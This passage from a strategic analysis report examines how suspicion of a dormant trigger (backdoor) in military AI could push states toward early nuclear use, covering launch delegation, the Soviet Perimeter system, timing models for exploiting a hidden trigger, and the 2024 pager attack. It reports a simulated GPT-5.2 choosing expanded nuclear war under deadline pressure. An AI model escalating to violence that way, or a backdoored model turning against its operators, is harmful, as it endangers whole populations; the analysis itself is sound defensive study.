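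These numbers do not isolate the effect of time. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so games with a deadline also differed in story and stakes. Some of the change in GPT-5.2 may come from a plot about regime survival. A fair test would run each scenario with and without the time limit. The study also ran few games, and newer models have since replaced all three it tested.

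A deadline in these games also ended the contest, and the side losing at that point had lost for good. In a launch-on-warning decision, the deadline is the moment when weapons may stop being usable. In both cases, a player who expects to be worse off afterwards has a reason to gamble beforehand. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure could bias its judgements towards worst-case readings. Six turns later, with the end near, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign. A commander who asked such a model for advice during a missile warning might get both a caveat about this bias and a recommendation to fire.

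The simulation also sometimes replaced a chosen move with a more violent one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the player whose move had changed knew the change was accidental. This happened to GPT-5.2 twice in games with a deadline, and both times the replacement turned a severe but limited choice into full nuclear war. None of these studies comes closer to modelling compromised forces. A state whose weapons had fired on their own would know that it had not given the order, but its opponent would see only the launch and would have its own ten minutes to decide.

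## Delegating or automating the decision to fire

A leader has less reason to fire within ten minutes if the forces can retaliate without him. An enemy who wants to prevent retaliation can destroy the missiles or stop the order. The order is often the easier target, because it comes from a few people in one capital and travels over links that a warhead, a hacker or a dormant trigger could break. Those links matter less if officers near the weapons, or a machine, can make the decision to fire. Some teams in the crisis game of 2018 to 2020 planned to delegate or automate the decision in this way without being prompted.

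### The always/never problem

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, has written since the 1980s about how the "always" and "never" requirements for nuclear weapons often conflict, because a measure that serves one can defeat the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the president stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal one if the president dies before sending the code. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, adds a third requirement, that civilians control nuclear weapons more tightly than any others.

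In a 1992 article about new nuclear powers, Feaver asked why some governments keep tight control of their weapons, which he called assertive, while others loosen it, which he called delegative. He thought the two most important conditions were how little time a government would have to use its weapons before an attack disabled them, and how well civilian leaders and the armed forces got on. A government tends to delegate if it fears a sudden attack and trusts its officers, but one that fears a coup tends to keep control in the capital, even if that makes its arsenal easier to disable.

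Suspicion of a dormant trigger affects both conditions. It makes the government think it has less time, which favours delegation. But somebody must have planted the trigger, and if the government suspects an officer or a military contractor, it will trust its own people less and may centralise authority.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the American armed forces to use nuclear weapons without asking him first "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or his stand-in. According to Feaver and Geers, Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked his defence secretary to make sure every commander understood them the same way. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, up to seven senior commanders held authority of this kind. During the Cuban missile crisis, NATO's commander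 in Europe had advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

Advance orders that let commanders fire without the president still work if the enemy kills him or cuts every line out of Washington, and he can take the authority back once he is in touch again. They also cost almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive any attack might be unaffordable. But a commander with this authority must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so he could make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. A lock that needs a code from Washington would prevent this, but it would also defeat the purpose of the advance order.

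General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command, came to believe that he could act alone if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes gathering for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which would have been a first strike. Advance orders take away the president's reason to fire first, but they can give an officer closer to the danger the same temptation. Feaver and Geers point out that officers may want to protect their forces when civilians would rather accept losses to avoid a wider war.

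An order written in advance also has to specify the enemy. A 1960s plan called Furtherance provided, in some circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended that commanders be able to target either country alone, and that they answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Until then, China could have suffered a full nuclear attack for something the Soviet Union had done. A trigger in a neural network rarely shows who put it there, so a standing order for that case would be even more likely to name the wrong country.

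The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these authorisations in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remain. No commander ever used one, which is reassuring, but seven commanders over nineteen years make only about 130 commander-years of experience. By the same calculation as for the game teams, this record is compatible with a rate just above 2% a year for each commander, or about a one-in-seven chance each year that one of the seven fires.

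### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers often call Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion with radiation, ground-shock and air-pressure sensors. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was not active, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer still made the final decision, but with little information and little time. The system may still exist in some form.

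Perimeter's purpose was partly to make waiting easier. After interviewing people who had worked on the system, Nicholas Thompson reported in Wired in 2009 that it gave Soviet leaders an alternative to launching on a doubtful warning. They could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter could relieve use-or-lose pressure even though Moscow kept it secret, because that pressure acts on a state's own leaders. Strategists have mocked the secrecy because a secret threat deters nobody.

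A trigger hidden in the communications system could have met one of Perimeter's conditions by cutting the link to the leadership. But it could not have faked an explosion on three kinds of sensor, and an engineer could read the rules that connected them. The design protected the Soviet Union from a compromised link because its instruments were simple and separate. It would lose that protection if a single learned model interpreted all of them.

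### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea adopted its law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022, replacing one from 2013, according to APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*. Under the law, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if the command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", according to the state news agency's English text, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*.

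"Automatically" may not mean that a machine fires. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that the strike has to follow an "operation plan decided in advance". Kim Jong Un also keeps sole authority over nuclear use. Ankit Panda, an American nuclear strategy expert, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were dead. That would be pre-delegation, much like Eisenhower's. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built anything like Perimeter.

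North Korea also wrote its policy of building up nuclear forces into its constitution in September 2023, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). The parliament revised the constitution again in March 2026. According to a South Korean intelligence account summarised in Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, the new Article 89 puts Kim in command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use to the nuclear forces command, whose members he appoints. The constitutional power to delegate is new, but the provision for an automatic strike was already in the 2022 law in nearly the same words, although some reports, such as IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, presented it as new in 2026.

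The full text of North Korea's revised constitution appeared on a state website in November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the text confirms earlier accounts of Kim's stronger authority. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) cites a South Korean newspaper that found it consistent with the version Seoul had already obtained.

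North Korea's law sets a much looser condition for a strike than Perimeter does. An attack that endangers the command system is enough, even without a nuclear explosion or a lost communications link. Like Russia's published policy, the law could let officials treat the discovery of a hidden trigger in that system as grounds for a nuclear strike. More people may soon be in a position to make such judgements. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons and describes exercises that simulate tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean bases and ports, including practice in authenticating orders.

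American and Soviet planners feared a surprise attack on their capitals. Bulin links the North Korean revision to American and Israeli operations against foreign leaders earlier in 2026 (the capture of Venezuela's president in January and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February). Fear of sabotaged software did not drive any of these decisions. The cases are good evidence that governments delegate or automate the decision to fire when they fear losing their command link, but weaker evidence that suspicion of an AI would have the same effect.

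### Trusting crews or trusting software

For a state that suspects its AI, delegating to people and automating retaliation have nearly opposite effects. If a government gives written orders to missile crews whose launchers, guidance and communications contain no part of the suspect model, a trigger in that model cannot stop the crews from firing. British prime ministers do something similar when they write a letter to the commander of each of the country's missile submarines, with instructions to follow if the government no longer exists. Such crews are a human fallback force, which reduces the use-or-lose pressure on leaders but increases the number of people able to fire.

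Delegation helps much less if the crews rely on the suspect AI to learn whether war has begun. The advance order might let them fire only after a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the capital. If the same model reports explosions and manages communications, one trigger could make it falsely report an explosion and cut off contact. As with a false missile warning, a third country would have more reason than the rival to plant such a trigger.

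If the suspect model decides when to retaliate, a trigger that disables it also stops the retaliation, so leaders gain nothing from automating the decision. A trigger that turns the model against the state could launch missiles with nobody in a position to refuse. In their survey of the debate, Schwartz and Horowitz mention that an attacker who hacked an automated launch system could use it to start a war or to prevent a reply.

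Software can also fail because its operators' fears bias the data they give it. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union ran a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators selected data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study, reports that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Officials who already suspect sabotage could bias a modern model in the same way.

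A learned model is a worse choice for automating the decision to fire than Perimeter's fixed rules. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two reasons. There is no data from nuclear wars to train such a model on, and an enemy could influence its decisions by manipulating its inputs, which AI developers have found very hard to prevent. An attacker who has planted a dormant trigger in the model can do this especially reliably, because they prepared its response in advance.

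Several governments have promised not to let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the American human-in-the-loop policy later in 2022, a former official told ChinaTalk, and an American defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. Russia has made no such pledge. Chris McGuire, another former official ChinaTalk interviewed, said the restriction should cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons and that AI belongs throughout the rest of the command system, including early warning.

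The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on definitions. A human would still be in the loop if a colonel fired because a compromised model had reported that the capital was destroyed.

### How much error delegation can bear

The invented figures from the earlier calculation roughly illustrate the effect of delegation. In that example, the government is fairly sure its forces are compromised (c = 0.8), thinks a trigger would probably stop its retaliation (f = 0.8), fears being left defenceless (V = 100, D = 200) and thinks early use would probably outrun the trigger (g = 0.1). It strikes first if it puts the chance of an attack above 55%. If advance orders to crews outside the suspect network cut f to 0.2, the threshold rises to 77%, close to the 80% for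 a government that trusts its forces completely.

Against this, the government has to set u, the chance that someone fires by mistake or without authority during the crisis. If no attack was coming, that firing starts a war and costs W = 80. Delegation is worthwhile only if

(1 − a) × u × W < a × c × (fall in f) × V

| Chance of an attack during the crisis (a) | Highest tolerable u if V = 20 | Highest tolerable u if V = 100 |
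|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 12% | 60% |

The same orders can be too risky in a quiet month but worth the risk on the eve of war. The risk also grows with the number of people who hold them. If each commander has a 0.1% chance of firing wrongly during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is 0.7% with seven commanders and 3.9% with forty. At a 10% chance of attack and V = 20, the risk is acceptable with seven commanders but not with forty. A government therefore has reason to write orders that go to few commanders and take effect only in a crisis.

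If the government instead automates retaliation with the suspect model, f does not fall, because the trigger that disables the forces also disables the launch software. The right-hand side is then zero, so no chance of accidental launch is worth accepting. Automation would still protect against an enemy killing the leaders before they can give an order, but a separate system with simple rules could do that without the suspect AI.

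A mistaken launch of conventional weapons does less harm, so a state can accept a higher risk of error when it delegates. If W is 20 instead of 80, every tolerable u in the table is four times as high. The last figure then exceeds 100%, so any risk of error would be acceptable in that case. Armies have long let local commanders fire in self-defence for a similar reason. But a separate crew often doesn't help with AI-guided drones, because the suspect model is inside the weapon.

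### Does automation make threats more believable?

Advocates of automated retaliation make two main arguments. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needed its own AI-based dead hand because new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave leaders too little time to respond. The other argument is that a threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can hit back is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. That would not stop a computer from launching unless its programmers made it a factor, so handing over the decision may make a leader's threat more believable.

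Schwartz and Horowitz tested the second argument in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps the decision. In the other, AI launches the weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. Respondents then estimated the chance of nuclear use if NATO attacked Russian troops in this way and said whether Britain should take part.

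The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, used about 1,060. The second left out a blunt statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used 117 members of parliament. Each MP read both versions in random order, because the sample was too small to split.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
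|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No clear change | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first experiment, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. That nine-point difference is only about ten people in this sample. The MPs' results are harder to interpret because automation made them less willing to risk nuclear use without making them think it was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or found it easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment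 tested neither.

Putin gained more from making his threat explicit than from automating it. The 2025 version of the study also included a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear use. Compared with that warning, an explicit threat that left the decision with Putin raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and an automated threat raised it by 0.56. The explicit threat alone therefore produced about 70% of the effect, so a leader who wants to be believed can get most of the benefit with no added risk of a machine launching by mistake.

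The experiments also concern a different kind of threat from the one a suspicious state needs to make. Putin is using nuclear threats to protect a conquest, and few people expect a government to risk its own destruction for that. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is much easier to believe. But a suspicious state's rival may think it cannot retaliate, and automation helps only if the automated system works. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as fundamentally defensive and warns mainly about offensive uses. It also calls for research on states that lack a secure second strike, which is closer to the case here.

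Schwartz and Horowitz note that a greater fear of accidents could help the state making the threat by frightening the other side into backing down. That may hold when the other side has a safe way to back down. In Schelling's game of surprise attack, though, a high enough chance of a mistaken launch by one side made it rational for the other to attack first. A state that automates its forces may therefore reduce its own fear of being disarmed but increase its rival's fear of being hit by accident. People in the public samples expected more accidents from automation, while the MPs did not, so it is unclear how strongly a real government would react.

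Those who read the automated version also learned that the system was switched on, and nothing in the scenario suggested that an enemy had tampered with it. A rival that had planted a trigger in such a system would know it was compromised. It might conclude that the machine would never fire, or would fire only when the rival wished, and go ahead with the attack that the automation was supposed to deter. Automation might make the threat more convincing to other countries, but the suspicious state most needs to deter that rival.

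## The pressure on the state that holds the trigger

That rival is also short of time. A trigger is useful only while it stays in the other side's forces, and the rival can't control how long that will be. Engineers may find it. Retraining the AI model for a new task may weaken it, although safety training failed to remove the triggers in Anthropic's experiments. The other side may also replace the model, removing the trigger without knowing it was there. A rival that knew the model was due for replacement in six months would know roughly when its trigger would become useless. In peacetime it can accept the loss and try to plant another, but in a crisis it may not get a second chance.

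### Why a trigger makes a poor threat

A state can often profit from a military advantage without fighting, by letting its opponent see it. This works for nuclear weapons because an enemy who knows about a missile still can't do much to stop it. Access to an enemy's computers is different, as Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. When the holder demands a concession, a vague threat sounds like a bluff, and a detailed one shows the victim what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and compare it to Pearl Harbor, where Japan could not warn the United States of what its fleet was about to do because the Americans would have dispersed their ships. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet its targets could patch against it within weeks of its discovery.

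A secret trigger is therefore a poor deterrent and is useful mainly in a fight, so its owner is tempted to use it while it still works. Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and considers the commitment problem the most dangerous. It is the only one of the 21 in which both sides could calculate correctly and still end up at war.

Gartzke and Lindsay's main historical example is Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, allegedly from a NATO source. The documents described blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. In this report's terms, the programme would have both disabled forces and turned them. The blocking would have worked only briefly, after which the Soviet Union would have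 repaired its links and expected an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the United States would have had one opportunity, which it would have had to combine with a massive strike. This is a reasonable reading of the plan, but the details are sketchy and no crisis tested it.

The commitment problem is weaker where the victim can't remove the access quickly. Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of implants in hardware that is hard to reach, and a trigger in a neural network is another. A holder could tell the victim that its air-defence model contains a trigger without making the trigger any easier to find. It could prove this by revealing one trigger phrase and claiming to have planted others. The victim could not patch the model in time but could switch it off, so disclosure would have roughly the same effect as firing the trigger. If the victim depends on the model too much to switch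 it off, the holder may win concessions, but the victim can go back on any agreement once it has a new model.

### When to use something that may work only once

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when the owner of a secret way into an enemy's systems should use it. In each period, the owner knows the current stakes, s, which are what it would gain by using the access now. It doesn't know future stakes, only how often high and low ones occur. Using the access may expose it, but a routine repair may remove it if the owner waits.

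The owner needs two probabilities. S, which Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now. P, or persistence, is the chance that it will still work if the owner leaves it alone. A discount, w, makes next year's gains count for less than today's, and V is what the resource is worth to its owner on average. (In the earlier calculations, V stood for the loss from being unable to retaliate.)

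Using the resource now brings s + w × S × V. Waiting brings w × P × V. Using it is therefore better once the stakes reach

T = w × V × (P − S)

This follows from Axelrod and Iliev's equation for V and agrees with their example, in which a die sets the stakes at 1 to 6 each year. With w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, they find that the owner should act on a 3 or higher. The formula gives a threshold of about 2.1, which also means acting on a 3 or higher.

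For a trigger in military AI, suppose that the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that they reach T is then 1 − T, and the average gain when they do is (1 + T)/2, so

V = (1 − T) × ((1 + T)/2 + w × S × V) + T × w × P × V

With w = 0.9, S = 0.2 and P = 0.8, the two equations give T ≈ 0.38. If P falls to 0.4, T falls to about 0.11.

| Chance that an unused trigger survives the period (P) | Threshold if it might survive use (S = 0.2) | Threshold if use always exposes it (S = 0) |
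|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 |

When the threshold falls from 0.38 to 0.11, the share of periods in which the holder would use the trigger rises from 62% to 89%. The trigger's value falls only from 0.70 to 0.62, because the holder makes up for its shorter life by using it sooner. A search that halves the trigger's chance of survival therefore pushes a rival to use it much sooner, while doing little to discourage the rival from keeping one.

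A state that expects its use of a trigger to go undetected will use it in smaller disputes. If a trigger makes interceptors miss only occasionally, the misses could pass for ordinary faults, so the state could use it in a border incident. A trigger that shuts down an entire air-defence network would be obvious, so the state has reason to save it for a war.

Axelrod and Iliev report that in one three-year period, other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in two popular web browsers, so a resource built on such flaws would have had a persistence, P, close to 1. A well-hidden trigger might persist as well against a search, judging by the method that recovered none of 16 adapted triggers. It has no such protection if the army replaces the model, unless the rival can also corrupt the new model's training data. P may therefore depend more on the army's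 purchasing schedule than on its engineers' skill at finding triggers.

They also considered what happens when more people look for flaws. Each flaw is then more likely to be found early, so its owner should use it sooner and for a smaller gain. Better public methods for finding triggers should have the same effect on triggers already planted, though they also make planting new ones less attractive.

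The paper applies the theory to four cases. Stuxnet relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, but it was stealthy enough to stay hidden for 17 months. The stakes were also high, so the theory recommends early use, which is what happened. In September 2010, China halted rare-earth exports to get back a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. It succeeded within three days, but Japan and the United States then invested in other sources. China controlled 97% of the world's exports and could have kept that power for years, and Axelrod and Iliev think it should have waited for something more important. These cases show that the theory can describe real decisions, but they don't test it well, because Axelrod and Iliev judged the probabilities afterwards and a suitable choice of P and S can explain almost any timing.

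### How a hunt can hasten an attack

A government that suspects a trigger during a crisis will want to search for it. If the rival notices the search, P drops and the rival becomes willing to act at lower stakes. In the example, a rival that puts the stakes at 0.25 waits while P is 0.8 but acts once P falls to 0.4. If it had put the stakes at 0.9, it would have acted anyway. The search is therefore most dangerous in a moderate crisis, when the rival would otherwise have kept the trigger in reserve.

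Axelrod and Iliev's theory fits a crisis imperfectly because it assumes that the stakes in one period don't depend on the stakes in the last. They note that it would be better to allow for such dependence over very short intervals, and the stakes in a crisis do depend on each other from day to day. Suppose firing the trigger today would gain the holder 40, but war will probably break out tomorrow, when firing it would gain 80. If the trigger has a 90% chance of lasting the night, waiting is worth 72, so the holder waits. If a hunt for the trigger cuts that chance to 40%, waiting is worth 32, so the holder fires today and diplomats lose a day they would otherwise have had.

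The stakes also have to include what the holder would lose by using the trigger. Shutting down a rival's forces achieves little unless an attack follows, so the net gain is what the holder would gain from starting a war, minus the damage the victim could still do in return. For a holder facing a rival with safe submarines, that figure is usually negative. The threshold in the table never falls below zero, so even certain loss of the trigger should not make such a holder attack. One exception is a holder that expects the victim to attack once the victim's forces are sound again, because it would count losing the trigger as a harm in itself and might accept some damage to prevent that.

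Gartzke and Lindsay accordingly see the most danger where a strong state faces a weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state has the skill to break in and can hope to survive whatever the weaker state's small arsenal could still do. They describe the effect as a slight increase in a tiny risk of nuclear war. With conventional AI forces, the victim's retaliation would do less damage, so more states holding the trigger would see a gain in striking, and time pressure would matter to more of them.

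Fighting further shortens the time a trigger stays usable. Lindsay describes a "cyber effectiveness window", which closes as wartime damage and emergency procedures change the systems an attacker has penetrated. An army at war might switch to a backup model, load new maps or cut its drones off from outside messages, and any of these could leave a trigger useless. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about cyber weapons in general. In lesser disputes, states may treat a cyberattack as a way to relieve pressure, but when war already seems likely, they are tempted to use cyber weapons early because they believe these work best by surprise.

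The holder also can't be sure the trigger works. Testing it on the victim's deployed system risks exposure, and the victim may have changed the model since. This doubt should lower the expected gain and make the holder more cautious. However, players in the crisis game who could attack an enemy's command system tended to overlook such uncertainty.

### The pagers of September 2024

The best-documented case of a state acting under this pressure involves explosives rather than software. Israel had covertly sold Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives inside. According to a New York Times report cited by The National (2024), on 17 September 2024 Israel sent the pagers a message in Arabic that seemed to come from Hezbollah's leaders. The pagers then blew up across Lebanon and in Syria. The first count was at least nine dead, including a child, and 2,800 wounded.

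In Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024), a former Israeli official said Israel had planned to use the pagers as a surprise opening blow in an all-out war. Three American officials said Israel acted when it did because it feared Hezbollah would discover the operation. One of them, describing the reasons Israel gave Washington, called it "a use it or lose it moment". Al-Monitor was the first to report that two Hezbollah members had doubts about the devices, according to Ynetnews' *Hezbollah suspicion prompts Israel to rush Lebanon pager attack, report says*.

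The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* summarises a New York Times report that Israel set off the pagers six days after learning that some were on their way to Iran for examination. Israel had earlier used a drone to kill a Hezbollah technician who suspected the pagers. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later gave his own account at a conference in Jerusalem, quoted in Ynetnews' *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*. He said he decided to act after learning that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran, where scanning them would take a day. He said the campaign in Lebanon started three weeks earlier than planned, "while the military still needed time to prepare for war".

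However, sources told The Jerusalem Post that Israel had planned the timing of the pager blasts and that no discovery had forced it (*Hezbollah beeper blasts*, 2024). The newspaper noted that Israel had already been moving forces north, and that losing the pagers made Hezbollah's commanders meet in person. Israel killed several of them at such a meeting three days after the blasts.

The fear of discovery is nevertheless fairly well established. Several outlets reported it independently, and the prime minister who made the decision has confirmed it. But most of the evidence ultimately comes from Israeli officials, and Netanyahu had reasons to make the decision sound urgent. The Washington Times (2024) relays Israeli media reports that he had overruled senior defence and political figures. He also dates the news about Iran to the third week of September, about a week later than the New York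 Times does. Israel had probably decided to escalate against Hezbollah that autumn, and the fear of losing the pagers probably determined which week it did so.

The pager attack therefore supports the claim that a state will act early if it fears its sabotage will be discovered. The formula leaves out another effect of that fear, which also brought forward the war, before Israel's own army was ready. The attack is weaker evidence about nuclear rivals, because Israel and Hezbollah had already been exchanging fire for eleven months and Hezbollah could not destroy Israel in return. An Israeli government facing a nuclear state might have let the pagers be discovered rather than detonate them.

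Using the pagers also ended their value, as S = 0 assumes. According to Fortune (2024), a former Israeli agent told a television interviewer that Israel could not use them again "because we already did that". He said it had moved on to the next thing and would leave its enemies guessing. Officials told Axios that fear of other breaches might deter Hezbollah from retaliating for a time. A holder with several triggers therefore has an extra reason to use one, since a successful use could create that fear and a secret threat could not.

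### What the suspicious state does about the clock

A government that understands the holder's position knows that its own search could provoke the attack. The figures used so far, all invented, illustrate the effect. Suppose the government is 80% sure that its rival has planted a trigger, and thinks a rival without one would attack with a probability of 20%. It has no idea how high the rival rates the stakes, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and it assumes that a rival that fires the trigger also attacks. Before the hunt, the chance of attack is

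0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 54%

If the rival sees the hunt and P falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the 62% becomes 89% and the chance of attack rises to about 75%. In the earlier calculation, a government that was probably compromised but expected to outrun the trigger would strike first if the chance of attack was above 74%. That government would have waited before the hunt but would now strike, although it has found nothing. If it did not know which kind of trigger it faced, its threshold would be 85% and it would still wait.

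The holder can work this out too. It may expect the frightened government to strike, and so use the trigger sooner. Schelling worried about this kind of situation, but here both sides have a shorter deadline. Neither Schelling's game nor Axelrod and Iliev's theory covers both deadlines together, and Axelrod and Iliev say that theirs needs extending to two sides that can each exploit the other. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, takes a first step by adding a hidden ability to sabotage launches to the game of chicken.

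A state that searches its AI forces for a trigger may be unable to keep the search secret. Israel learned that three pagers out of thousands were going to Iran for a scan, and a rival able to plant a trigger in an army's AI may well have a source among the people who maintain it. Speed helps more than secrecy, because the rival is under pressure to use the trigger from the moment it notices a search until the trigger is gone. On this argument, taking all suspect units out of service together is less dangerous than inspecting them one at a time for a week. However, it also leaves the state without those units all at once, which may tempt the rival just as much to attack.

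A government that finds and removes a trigger must then decide whether to tell the rival that holds it. Silence may be worse, because the rival would still expect the government's forces to fail and might start a war relying on a trigger that no longer works. The government gives up little by telling, since it has already removed the trigger, although Gartzke and Lindsay expect the discovery to sour relations by proving hostile intent. A government that has found nothing could make the same announcement as a bluff. If the rival believed it, the rival would no longer feel pressure to use the trigger before it was found, but it might also test the claim by firing the trigger.

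## Force designs and doctrines that make waiting safer

A government that prepares before a crisis has better options than bluffing. The design of its forces determines how much of them a single trigger can affect, and its doctrine determines what leaders and crews do when they suspect a trigger. Most of the proposals below come from work on hackers and nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows how any of them would work in a force that contained a dormant trigger, so the case for each rests on reasoning and on experience with other kinds of failure.

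### A fallback force without the suspect AI

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought a government should plan as if intruders were already inside its systems. His *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) recommended giving up some benefits of digital technology to protect the most important systems, for example by removing functions that are merely convenient and keeping people or analogue equipment as a check. His minimum standard was that insecure computers should never leave the country unwilling or unable "to act on a decision fundamental to our national security" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*). The word "unwilling" extends this standard to a leader who no longer trusts weapons that still work.

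Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer applied the same assumption to nuclear weapons and recommended keeping some non-digital systems. They also cite the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and in 2017 proposed a "thin line" of nuclear and conventional strike systems able to withstand cyberattack.

For a state that suspects its AI, the equivalent is a set of units that can receive an order, find a target and fire without the suspect model. Such a fallback force lowers use-or-lose pressure because a leader who waits has less to lose. In the earlier calculation, it raised the threshold for a first strike from 74% to 78%. It has a larger effect on launch on warning. In the example where V was 100, a leader who expected a trigger to stop retaliation after impact would fire if the warning was more than 53% likely to be true. If a fallback force cuts the chance that retaliation fails from 80%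 to 20%, that threshold rises to 89%. The trigger holder also gains less by attacking, since part of the victim's force would still hit back.

No part of a fallback force should depend on the suspect AI. A missile crew with paper orders still depends on it if the AI schedules their maintenance or picks their targets. Planners can trace some of these links on a diagram, but the surest test is to switch the AI off for a week and see what stops working.

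The United States is replacing older nuclear equipment with digital systems. Kier, Rand and Thies (2022), in *"Hacking" Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, note that one command system ran on floppy discs until 2019, and cite an estimate that almost nine in ten planned nuclear programmes include new digital parts. A fallback against AI triggers can still be digital, however. An ordinary guidance computer with fixed software will do, because engineers can read its code and compare it with a trusted copy. Avoiding neural networks in a few systems should cost much less than avoiding computers.

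Keeping people in practice is the harder part of maintaining a fallback force. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, argues that operators who only approve a machine's actions lose their skills and stop paying attention. Its main example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that halted so often, with such obscure error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Six patients received overdoses and three died. Crews of a fallback force would need to do the whole job by hand often enough to stay good at it, which would take training time away from the AI systems the army expects to use.

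A small fallback force could also make a first strike more tempting. If a trigger would stop all the state's other forces, a rival could disarm the state by destroying only the fallback force. The fallback units therefore have to be hard to find as well as free of the suspect AI.

### Whether an older force still deters

A fallback force is useful only if the rival fears it, and AI may be making older forces less frightening. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the war with Iran, US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven targeting software to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. An army that returned to manual targeting mid-war against such an opponent might lose before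 it hit many targets.

This is limited evidence that older forces no longer deter. Iran was already far weaker than the United States, and a count of strikes does not show who is winning. A war between two equal armies, only one of which relied on AI, would be a better test, but there has not been one.

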